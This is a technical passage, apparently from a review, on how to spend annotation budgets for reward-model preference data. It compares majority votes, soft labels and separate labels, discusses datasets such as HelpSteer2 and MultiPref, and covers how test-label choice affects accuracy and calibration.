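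Sheng and colleagues gained more by choosing which examples to relabel. They gave every example three labels and then bought further labels two at a time. Choosing the examples with the most evenly split votes fails in the long run. With annotators who are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves practically no doubt about the answer, but it is more evenly split than a vote of 3 to 0, which is wrong about 23% of the time. Following this rule therefore means buying more and more labels for a few divided examples and never relabeling the unanimous mistakes.

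A better rule combined the uncertainty left by the votes with the uncertainty of a model trained on the other data. It raised average accuracy across the datasets to 79.5%, from 73.7% when every example got the same number of labels. On preference data, however, such a rule could waste money on pairs that divide the annotator pool evenly, because no number of votes would settle them.

The simulated annotators in these experiments made independent errors and were equally accurate on every example. Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to violate both conditions. Either violation reduces how much a vote can improve on a single label, as the summarisation figures illustrate.

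### Voting or separate labels

A developer who has already paid for repeated labels must still choose between combining them and training on each one separately. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. Combining labels by majority vote removes a smaller share of the errors when the error rate is higher. A vote of three cuts an error rate of 20% to about 10%, but it only cuts 40% to 35%.

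Wei and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much worse a trained classifier does than the best available one. Voting lowers the bound by removing errors, while separate labels lower it by supplying more evidence, even though much of that evidence concerns the same items. Separate labels have the lower bound when

α / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / 2N),

where α is the drop in the error rate due to voting, N is the number of items, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The factor η describes how much the separate labels increase the effective number of items. The right-hand side shrinks as N grows, so larger datasets favour voting.

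They conclude that separate labels are preferable when labels are very noisy or annotators are few. The theorem does not support the claim about few annotators at the number of labels per item that annotation projects usually buy. Under their formula for η, the effective number of items does not increase until there are more than 25 labels per item. With three or five labels, the bound favours voting whenever voting removes any error.

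The case for separate labels with few annotators therefore rests on experiments, and their results are mixed. On CIFAR-10 with simulated errors, separate labels did better when noise was high or labels were few, and combined labels did better otherwise. On two datasets with two classes, the same number as in preference labels, combining tended to do better. Wei and colleagues attribute this to voting being more effective at removing errors when there are only two possible answers.

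With human labels, majority voting had a clear advantage when errors were rare. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels per image, fewer than 10% of them wrong. With 49 labels per image and an ordinary training loss, training on majority votes reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for training on separate labels. The advantage of voting was statistically significant across three training losses and several large numbers of labels per image. CIFAR-10N has three labels per image, about 18% of them wrong. On that dataset, training on separate labels reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for majority voting.

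In the CIFAR-10N comparison of separate labels with majority voting, the p-value was 0.708, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues present the result as a win for separate labels because they treated p-values above 0.05, rather than below it, as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis of no difference. Both methods also used the same images and the same labels, so none of these results shows whether the repeated labels were worth buying.

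### When the labelling model is wrong

In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, majority votes waste information if the training loss matches the way annotators really answer. If it doesn't match, voting has the advantage as the number of labels per pair grows, so the advantage of voting on CIFAR-10H need not contradict the theory.

Suppose that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Then the preference share is

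p = 0.9 × σ(score gap) + 0.05,

which levels off at 0.95 however much better one response is, whereas the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model continues towards 1. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss is then fitting the wrong curve. Annotators in the analysis can have curves of various shapes, but they must all still use the same underlying scoring rule.

The learned direction determines how the model ranks responses. With separate labels, its variance is proportional to (b + v/m)/n, where n is the number of pairs, m is the number of labels per pair, v measures the random variation in individual labels, and b measures the squared mismatch between the fitted curve and the true one, averaged over pairs. More labels per pair average out the random variation but not the mismatch, because each pair distorts the fitted direction a little and those distortions cancel only across many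 different pairs. With a fixed number of pairs, adding more separate labels eventually stops improving the ranking.

Adding labels per pair keeps improving an estimate based on majority votes even when the assumed logistic curve is wrong, because a vote depends mainly on whether annotators are more likely than not to prefer a given response. Both the true and assumed curves give a probability of one half where the two scores are equal, so the mismatch elsewhere matters little. With normally distributed features, n pairs and m labels per pair, the variance is proportional to 1/(n√m), the same rate as when the logistic curve is correct. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this robustness may justify cleaning labels when it is hard to model how people produce them.

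The argument holds the number of pairs fixed, however, so every additional label adds to the cost. The last column below is a derivation from their results, substituting n = B/m:

| Use of the labels, with the wrong curve | Variance with n pairs | Variance with a budget of B labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | (b + v/m)/n | (bm + v)/B |
| Majority votes | proportional to 1/(n√m) | proportional to √m/B |

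Under a fixed budget, the variance rises with the number of labels per pair, m, for both majority votes and separate labels. The penalty for majority votes is the same as before, but separate labels now do worse. When the mismatch dominates, quadrupling the labels per pair nearly quadruples their variance. Voting limits the damage from having too few pairs, which a developer could avoid by spending the budget on more pairs instead. Robustness is therefore a reason to combine labels by majority vote if a developer already has many per pair, but it does not by itself justify buying that many.

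When close calls are common, the penalty for labeling a pair repeatedly can shrink, but it never becomes a benefit. These rates describe large m, so they do not rule out a small advantage for three votes over one label when the assumed curve is badly wrong.

Another remedy for a wrong curve is to estimate its shape from the labels. Cheng and colleagues show that when this works, separate labels recover the faster rate of 1/(nm). Under a fixed budget, the number of labels per pair then again makes no difference.

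### Averaging and filtering in the HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia has built a series of public datasets around combined labels. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people rated model responses, with one annotator per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) switched to at least three per response because early explorations suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. If the three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people rated the response. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average.

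Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest to one another and removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining ratings were still too far apart. In total, checks by the annotation company and the researchers removed about half of the individual annotations.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar procedure to direct comparisons. Annotators chose a score from −3, meaning that response 1 is much better, to 3, meaning that response 2 is much better. They could not choose zero. The researchers took the three most similar scores, averaged them and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. These examples show how it works:

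| Scores | Three most similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −1 | −2, −2, −1 | average −1.67, rounded to −2: response 1 is better |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | spread of 4, so the pair is removed |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | average −0.33, rounded to 0, so the pair is not used for training |
| −2, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | response 1 is better |

The procedure differs from a majority vote in two ways. In the third row, two of the three annotators preferred response 1, so a vote would have produced a label, but averaging excludes the pair. In the last row, two of the five annotators clearly preferred response 2, but the procedure removes their scores before averaging. Removing them helps if they were mistakes, but if they came from people with different tastes, the final label hides a real division.

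The spread rule removed 10% of the pairs, and 22% of the remainder had a score of zero. Out of 100 pairs with three labels each, about 70 would therefore be usable for training, which works out to 4.3 labels per usable pair. A budget of 12,000 labels would yield about 2,800 training pairs, compared with 12,000 under single labelling without filtering.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They report that it rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after they selected the closest scores and removed pairs whose scores were widely spread, and to 0.878 after they also excluded the zeros. Deleting scores that disagree would raise kappa even if every score were random, so the increase does not show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

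Results look more impressive on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, but they don't show how much the repeated labels contributed. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 was therefore the better dataset, but it also had different prompts, responses from stronger models and stricter quality checks.

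In one comparison on a fixed set of pairs, *HelpSteer2-Preference* weighted each pair by the strength of its combined preference, so a pair with a score of 3 counted three times as much as a pair with a score of 1. RewardBench accuracy rose from 91.5% with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to 92.7%. A combined label can therefore show how strongly a response is preferred as well as which one is preferred, although a single annotator can also give a graded score.

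The other comparison concerned models that learned to write out annotators' reasons before choosing a response. Training on up to three people's reasons per pair gave 88.1%, compared with 86.1% for training on one person's. Using several people's reasons helped, but the model learned from their separate explanations, not from a merged one, and it had more explanations for the same pairs.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. They published the pairs that scored zero but again left them out of reward model training.

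Such pairs are excluded because a near-zero average may be noise. There is some reason to doubt that excluding them helps. The summarisation project's reward models did better with low-confidence labels than without them, and according to the earlier result, labels on evenly divided pairs are the most informative, other things being equal.

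## The case for keeping every label separate

When three annotators answer A, A, B, all three may have judged the pair well. If the third prefers shorter answers, the vote for B reflects a preference that some of the model's users will share, and a majority vote discards it. This is why proponents of keeping every label are willing to pay for repeated labelling. Their case depends on how much of the disagreement in preference data reflects taste, and on whether a reward model needs several labels on the same pair to learn these differences in taste.

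### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where every preference was slight. These made up about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

These rates do not by themselves show a deeply divided pool, and the causes of the disagreement matter more than its frequency. If one annotator in ten dissented on every pair, for whatever reason, four annotators would split on 34% of pairs and three on 27%.

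Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes, and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
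| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the text of the responses, without asking the annotators or having anyone judge a pair twice. If an annotator picks the much shorter of two responses, someone reading the text can't tell whether the annotator prefers brevity or chose carelessly. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another (Cohen's kappa of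 0.59 and 0.58).

One MultiPref example has the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first response discusses factors to consider, such as style, in 356 words. The second answers in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Someone choosing an expensive present might want the first, and someone asking in passing might want the second. The prompt doesn't show who is asking, so preferring either response isn't a mistake.

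Suppose three of four annotators prefer the long answer, and the reward model currently gives it a probability of 0.90. Training on the majority vote would raise that probability further, while training on the soft label would lower it towards 0.75.

### Soft labels and individual votes

A soft label carries more information about a pair than a single verdict. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses labels that can take values between 0 and 1, including a single annotator's "slightly better". The analysis assumes only that the labels on a pair average to the preference share. Coarse and fine labels then have the same expected loss, so with unlimited pairs they would produce the same reward model. With a limited number of pairs, finer labels give a tighter bound on the error because they vary less around that share.

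Their experiment gives an idea of the possible gain. They used a large reward model to assign each pair a preference share, then trained small reward models on either the exact share or one yes-or-no label drawn from it. The exact share is what a developer would get from an unlimited number of annotators per pair. For a 1-billion-parameter model, training on the exact share raised accuracy on similar unseen pairs only from 93.3% to 93.8%, but on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.9%. Some of the RewardBench gain may have come from copying a strong model, since the model that supplied the shares led that benchmark at the time. The experiment also used the same pairs for both kinds of label, so it did not compare designs with the same annotation budget.

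With only a few votes per pair, training on them individually may work better than averaging them. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested two ways of doing this on the CIFAR-10H images: cycling through an image's votes over passes through the data, and drawing one vote at random for each pass. Both beat soft labels when there were few votes per image and matched them when all the votes were available. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also prove that drawing votes at random has the same expected loss as soft labels, so its advantage must come from how training proceeds.

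Soft labels can cause trouble when developers train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For an evenly divided pair, the usual soft-label loss pushes the policy to treat both responses alike, even when there is good reason to favour one. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes multiplying the policy's implied score gap by 2s − 1, where s is the soft label for the preferred response, so a pair with a soft label of 0.95 keeps nearly its full effect and an evenly divided pair has none. The method therefore discards the most divided pairs, which proponents of separate labels most want to keep.

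### A reward with a mean and a variance

A Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split between two responses only by giving them equal scores. It also gives them equal scores when every annotator finds them equally good, so one cannot tell from the scores whether annotators are divided or indifferent.

In practice, reward models often fail to give similar scores to two responses that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the averaged helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Training a Bradley-Terry model on every MultiPref label made it less confident in general, but no better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

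Their alternative, the Mean-Var model, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The mean is how much people like the response on average, and the standard deviation is how much they differ. An annotator's verdict depends on the difference between the two rewards, which has a normal distribution with

mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B).

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly. In training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits the model's predicted probabilities for these verdicts to the verdicts the annotators gave.

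The following calculation shows what the variance adds. Both pairs have equal means, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat them identically.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Strongly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could pick out pairs with strongly diverging preferences. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, where guessing gives 0.5.

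| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier predicting the spread of ratings | not tested | 0.648 |

The new models did better than guessing, but 0.615 is still a weak score for a detector. Mean-Var ranked responses about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. The experiment did not include a Mean-Var model trained on one label per pair. Such a model is possible, since Mean-Var can also predict the probability of a single graded verdict, but the developer would need another way to set ρ.

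### Why comparisons leave the variance uncertain

The earlier mean-and-variance model came from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It learns only from which response won, treats the two rewards as independent, and gives

p = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, p is 0.76. Doubling all four numbers leaves p unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to both means. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons therefore cannot determine the means and variances, however many labels there are.

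Doubling every value would not change which responses look most divisive, so this result alone does not explain poor detection. The more practical difficulty is that one pair reveals only the ratio of the gap to the spread. A modest preference share can mean a small gap with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot. Comparing the same response with several others would help, because a divisive response loses to weak responses and beats strong ones more often than its mean would predict. But a response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one pair. Graded verdicts also help, because with fixed boundaries for ties and slight preferences, doubling every value would change how often the model predicts a tie.

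Fang and colleagues add a different kind of label, which they call an anchor. Each response, judged on its own, gets two yes-or-no labels that record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people would place a response above the first and 16% above the second. On a normal curve, these shares put the thresholds one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares were 69% and 31%, each threshold would be only half a standard deviation from the mean, so the mean would still be 0 but the standard deviation would be 2.

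With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on where the anchors came from. They also weakened the correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations. But Fang and colleagues took their anchors from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the gain may owe as much to the extra supervision as to solving the identification problem, and the learned variance does not necessarily measure how much people disagree. For a developer with a fixed budget, the method suggests asking a different question about each response instead of asking more people the same question.

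### Several reward models for one pool

If three quarters of annotators prefer the long answer about necklaces, any single reward model that learns this will score the long answer higher. A developer who wants to serve the other quarter too could train several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for a set of models in which the weighted share preferring each response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In this example, four equally weighted models would match the annotators if three preferred the long answer and one preferred the short one.

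The method builds a set of reward models one at a time. It trains the first on the vote shares. It then subtracts the set's predictions from those shares, trains the next model on the remainder and readjusts the weights. Each model can be used to train a separate policy, and the system can show users several answers or let them choose the policy that suits them.

On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched held-out vote shares better than any single model could if it had to predict 0 or 1 for every pair. That is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry model can predict values in between, such as 0.75 for the necklace pair. The comparison does not show that a set estimates vote shares better than a Bradley-Terry model would. The advantage of a set is that each member represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train a policy.

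Those points of view need not belong to real groups of people. Suppose half the pool prefers the short answer about necklaces and half prefers the short answer to a question about cookery. The vote shares are the same whether the same people like brevity both times or the two halves have nobody in common. Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot recover the true mixture of preferences without knowing who gave each label, and look for any set of points of view that fits the vote shares.

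### What single labels already estimate

Even if votes are kept separate, whether to buy several per pair remains an open question. Proponents of single labelling can argue that one label on each of many pairs also preserves disagreement, because annotators with different tastes label similar pairs differently.

The Bradley-Terry loss makes use of this. If a share p of the pool prefers A and the model predicts q, the expected loss for one randomly chosen annotator is

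−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q = p. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. With p = 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.76 and predicting 0.5 gives 0.69. Exaggerating the majority therefore increases the expected loss, even if each pair has only one label.

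When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model cannot match every preference share. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee et al., 2026) shows that training then finds the closest fit the formula allows in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. More labels on the same pairs would not remove the mismatch.

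The same reasoning applies to sets of reward models. Halpern and colleagues measure squared error, which is also a proper scoring rule. Using only m annotators per pair adds p(1 − p)/m to the expected error on each pair. For p = 0.7, that is 0.21 with one annotator and about 0.05 with four. The added error is the same for every candidate set, so it does not change which set fits best on average. Their bound on the remaining gap between error on training data and error on new data shrinks as the number of pairs grows, regardless of how many annotators label each pair. Under a fixed budget, single labelling therefore gives the tighter bound, although the bound ignores the benefit of less noisy vote shares.

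### What a second label adds

Single labels estimate the average preference share among pairs that the model cannot tell apart, but they do not show whether that average describes each pair. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bad fracture while the other half clearly do not. With one label per scan, the two cases look the same.

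A second, independent label separates them. Applied to 1,000 preference pairs, the example works out like this:

| The 1,000 pairs | One label each | Two labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Pool evenly divided on every pair | about 500 for A | about 500 pairs split |
| Everyone prefers A on half, B on the other half | about 500 for A | no pairs split |

If annotators agree on a pair but the model can't predict their choice, the model is missing something that people can see, and better features or more varied pairs could help. If annotators are evenly split, there is nothing more to find about which response the pool prefers. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate the average preference share and how much it varies between pairs. Adding more labels per pair improves the estimate of the full distribution of shares only slowly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*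 (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error in the recovered distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/t with t labels per item, when there are far more items than labels on each.

Repeated labels also allow a direct check of a single pair, but the check is crude with only a few votes. Four annotators will be unanimous one time in eight on a pair that divides the pool evenly, and will split about one time in three on a pair where 90% of the pool agrees.

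Even an unlimited number of people judging the same pair would not show why they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous yes-or-no labels on a pair determine only the average preference. An even vote is consistent with at least three situations:

| Situation behind an even vote | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would abstain if allowed |
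|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds them equal but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies lasting disagreement, and allowing abstentions identifies the pairs on which people have no preference. Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 got its repeated labels by asking the same people again, which weakens the claim that most disagreement in these datasets is taste. Asking twice also relies on the assumption that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their tastes. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make a passing preference look like a lasting one.

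Diagnosing individual pairs this way would take a great many labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per pair, in addition to the repeats and the labels with an abstain option. Counting only the ordinary labels, a budget of 12,000 would cover 23 pairs. Pooling results over many pairs takes far fewer labels per pair, but measures disagreement only for the dataset as a whole.

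### Knowing who disagreed

Some questions about a pool depend on who gave each label. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader choosing between summaries, with these rewards:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
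| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. But if each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins a 50.3% share of preferences against each of the others. A reward model that learned every share perfectly would rank the medium summary first, although two of the three types strongly prefer another summary. More anonymous labels would not help, because the shares do not show how strongly each type feels.

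Shirali and colleagues find that even limited information about annotators helps. They derive an approximate correction for training a policy directly when each labelled pair comes with another labelled by the same person. Single labelling can also supply these matched pairs if annotators' identities are recorded. A method guaranteed to find the best policy needs a label from every type of user on every pair, which requires repeated labelling. This method can learn only from pairs on which all types agree, and the researchers prove that no method of this kind can use the rest.

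Developers can also use annotators' identities to model them individually. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes several approaches for subjective language tasks, including training a separate model for each annotator, giving a shared model one output per annotator, and grouping annotators who tend to agree. Separate models need many labels from each person. MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled about 225 pairs each, while HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators labelled about 75 each.

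Grouping annotators by agreement is easiest when they have judged the same pairs, but ordinary repeated labelling produces little overlap. If MultiPref's labels were spread evenly, any two annotators would have only about 3.5 pairs in common, too few to tell whether they have similar preferences. Having everyone judge a small shared set of pairs would work better. With 60 annotators giving 200 labels each, a shared set of 20 pairs would use 1,200 of the 12,000 labels and leave 10,800 for new pairs.

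## Which labels the reward model should be tested against

Annotators also produce the labels used to measure held-out accuracy, so experimenters must choose between one label and several per pair for the test set as well as the training set. The choice for the test set can change a reward model's score by several points and can change which of two models scores higher.

### One model, several scores

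Suppose half the pairs in a test set are clear, with a preference share p of 0.9, and half are close, with p = 0.6. A reward model that always picks the more popular response cannot do any better, yet its accuracy depends on the test label:

| Test label | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 65% | 81% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 68% | 84% |
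| Three annotators, unanimous pairs only | 99.9% | 77% | 94% |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an experimenter buys one dataset with one label per pair and another with three, and holds out a tenth of each for testing. The model trained on repeated labels is then tested against majority-vote labels, which can give it a six-point lead even if both models have learned the same thing.

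A common test set removes that advantage, but which model scores higher can still depend on the type of label. Suppose model X picks the popular response on every clear pair but on only half of the close ones, while model Y picks it on 90% of clear pairs and 85% of close ones.

| Test label | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Majority of three | 73.6% | 74.1% |
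| Majority of the whole pool | 75.0% | 87.5% |

With single labels, picking the popular response on a close pair raises the chance of a match only from 40% to 60%, so Y's strength on these pairs adds little to its score. Both results are correct, because X agrees more often with a randomly drawn annotator and Y agrees more often with the pool's majority. The experimenter has to decide which kind of agreement matters.

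Even a perfect model can score well below 100%, so an accuracy figure needs a reference point. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. The panels split 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. On average, a designer matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, and the researchers treat this figure as a ceiling for reward models. Their best model reached 61.1%.

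That ceiling is too high, because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time on average. If we instead compare each designer with the other four, giving half credit for ties, the published splits imply agreement of about 60%. By that standard, the model predicts the panel about as well as another designer would.

### Why accuracy and calibration can disagree

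Return to the clear and close pairs, and suppose one reward model has learned the preference shares exactly. It predicts 0.90 and 0.60. Another model, trained on majority votes of three, has learned how often such a majority prefers the popular response, so it predicts 0.97 and 0.65. Both models rank every pair the same way and have the same accuracy on any test set. Their average loss differs, but the test label determines which model has the lower loss:

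| Test label | Model predicting 0.90 and 0.60 | Model predicting 0.97 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Majority of three | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Here the single labels correctly favour the better-calibrated model. Against majority votes, the model with the correct shares looks underconfident.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in real data from a language task with three possible answers and 100 human votes per item. It measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. An oracle that predicted the exact vote shares had perfect accuracy against the majority labels but a calibration error of 0.25. An ordinary language model with 74% accuracy had a lower calibration error of 0.14.

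Training on majority votes can improve accuracy while harming calibration. Majority votes can give a better ranking when the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong and each pair has many labels. But Cheng and colleagues expect only the model trained on separate labels to be calibrated. Their theory predicts that majority voting makes calibration worse as the number of labels per pair grows, because the majority becomes more predictable.

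Some of this overconfidence is easy to correct. In the example, multiplying the second model's score gaps by 0.62 brings its predictions to 0.90 and 0.59, and a modest set of single labels is enough to estimate that factor. Rescaling works less well when a model is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others. When Baan and colleagues rescaled their language model's confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

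### Training on one label and testing on a vote

Training and test labels can be of different kinds. For the MultiPref experiments in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues trained their baseline on one label per pair but tested it on MultiPref's official majority-vote labels. They first removed pairs with very long texts, which left 9,846 of the 10,461. In each of the 30 runs, they held out a different random set of 2,000 pairs for testing. They dropped ties from both training and testing.

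This protocol imitates a developer who buys one label per pair, while giving every reward model the same, less noisy test. It would also suit a fixed-budget comparison. One reward model could be trained on one label for each of the 7,846 remaining pairs, and another on three labels for each of 2,615 of those pairs, at almost exactly the same cost.

Dropping ties complicates the budget comparison, however, because a developer would also have paid for the ties, which were about 26% of the labels. At that rate, 12,000 single labels would yield about 8,800 training pairs. A pair with three labels can lose one to a tie and still have two usable labels, so single labelling loses a larger share of its pairs when ties are dropped.

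### How to spend a test budget

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked how to divide a fixed number of test labels among items to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, meaning the one that agrees more often with the majority of the whole annotator pool. They prove that, for a sufficiently large budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. They name reward modelling as one of the tasks with this yes-or-no form.

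A simplified version of the argument shows why. If each label matches the pool's majority with probability q, noise shrinks the expected accuracy gap between the classifiers by a factor of 2q − 1. A majority of three restores some of that gap, multiplying it by

1 + 2q(1 − q),

which is at most 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many items divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73, which is always the larger improvement.

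For example, suppose q = 0.75, one reward model is truly two points better than another, and the two disagree on a fifth of pairs. With 6,000 single-labelled test pairs, the expected gap is 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.58 points, so the better model scores higher about 96% of the time. With 2,000 pairs labelled by three annotators each, the expected gap is 1.4 points with a standard error of 1.0, and the figure falls to about 92%.

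The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked almost five billion combinations of settings, including very small test sets. Single labels consistently did best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for human ratings of machine translation. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings of the systems than rating half as many documents twice.

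Dorner and Hardt allow that repeated labels may still be worthwhile if unlabelled items are expensive, if the experimenter needs a precise accuracy figure, or if label errors are more common on the items where the better classifier has the advantage. Models X and Y are an example of the last case. Y is better on close pairs, where single labels often disagree with the pool's majority, so even unlimited single labels would favour X.

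Researchers at Google appear to give the opposite advice. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. Their advice comes from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study that compared two artificial models on items resembling those in real datasets. Model A's answers followed the same probabilities as the human raters' answers, and model B's followed a distorted version. The researchers varied the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 and looked for the design that most reliably showed A to be better.

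They used several measures of quality. Accuracy compares the most common human answer with the model's most common answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers by adding up the differences between their shares. The table gives the number of raters per item with the strongest statistical evidence, at the smallest budget that reached significance:

| Task | Possible answers | Best for accuracy | Best for total variation |
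|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 1 | 120 |
| Offensive text | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| Chatbot safety | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 100 | 240 |

The two studies largely agree on accuracy. The one large exception has twelve possible answers, so Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover it. In a simulation of the toxicity data with 2,500 labels, A scored higher than B on accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 70% with five and 65% with ten.

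The disagreement is therefore about the goal. Dorner and Hardt want to know which model matches the majority more often, whereas the advice to use many raters applies when the goal is to match the distribution of opinion on each item. Even then, adding a few raters may not help. In the same toxicity simulation, ranking by total variation was correct 86% of the time with one rater, 78% with five and 87% with 250.

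Total variation needs many raters partly because it favors exaggerated predictions when there are few. Suppose 70% of the pool prefers A. Against one annotator's label, a prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.42 on average, while a prediction of 1 is off by only 0.30. Squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss avoid this problem because they are proper scoring rules.

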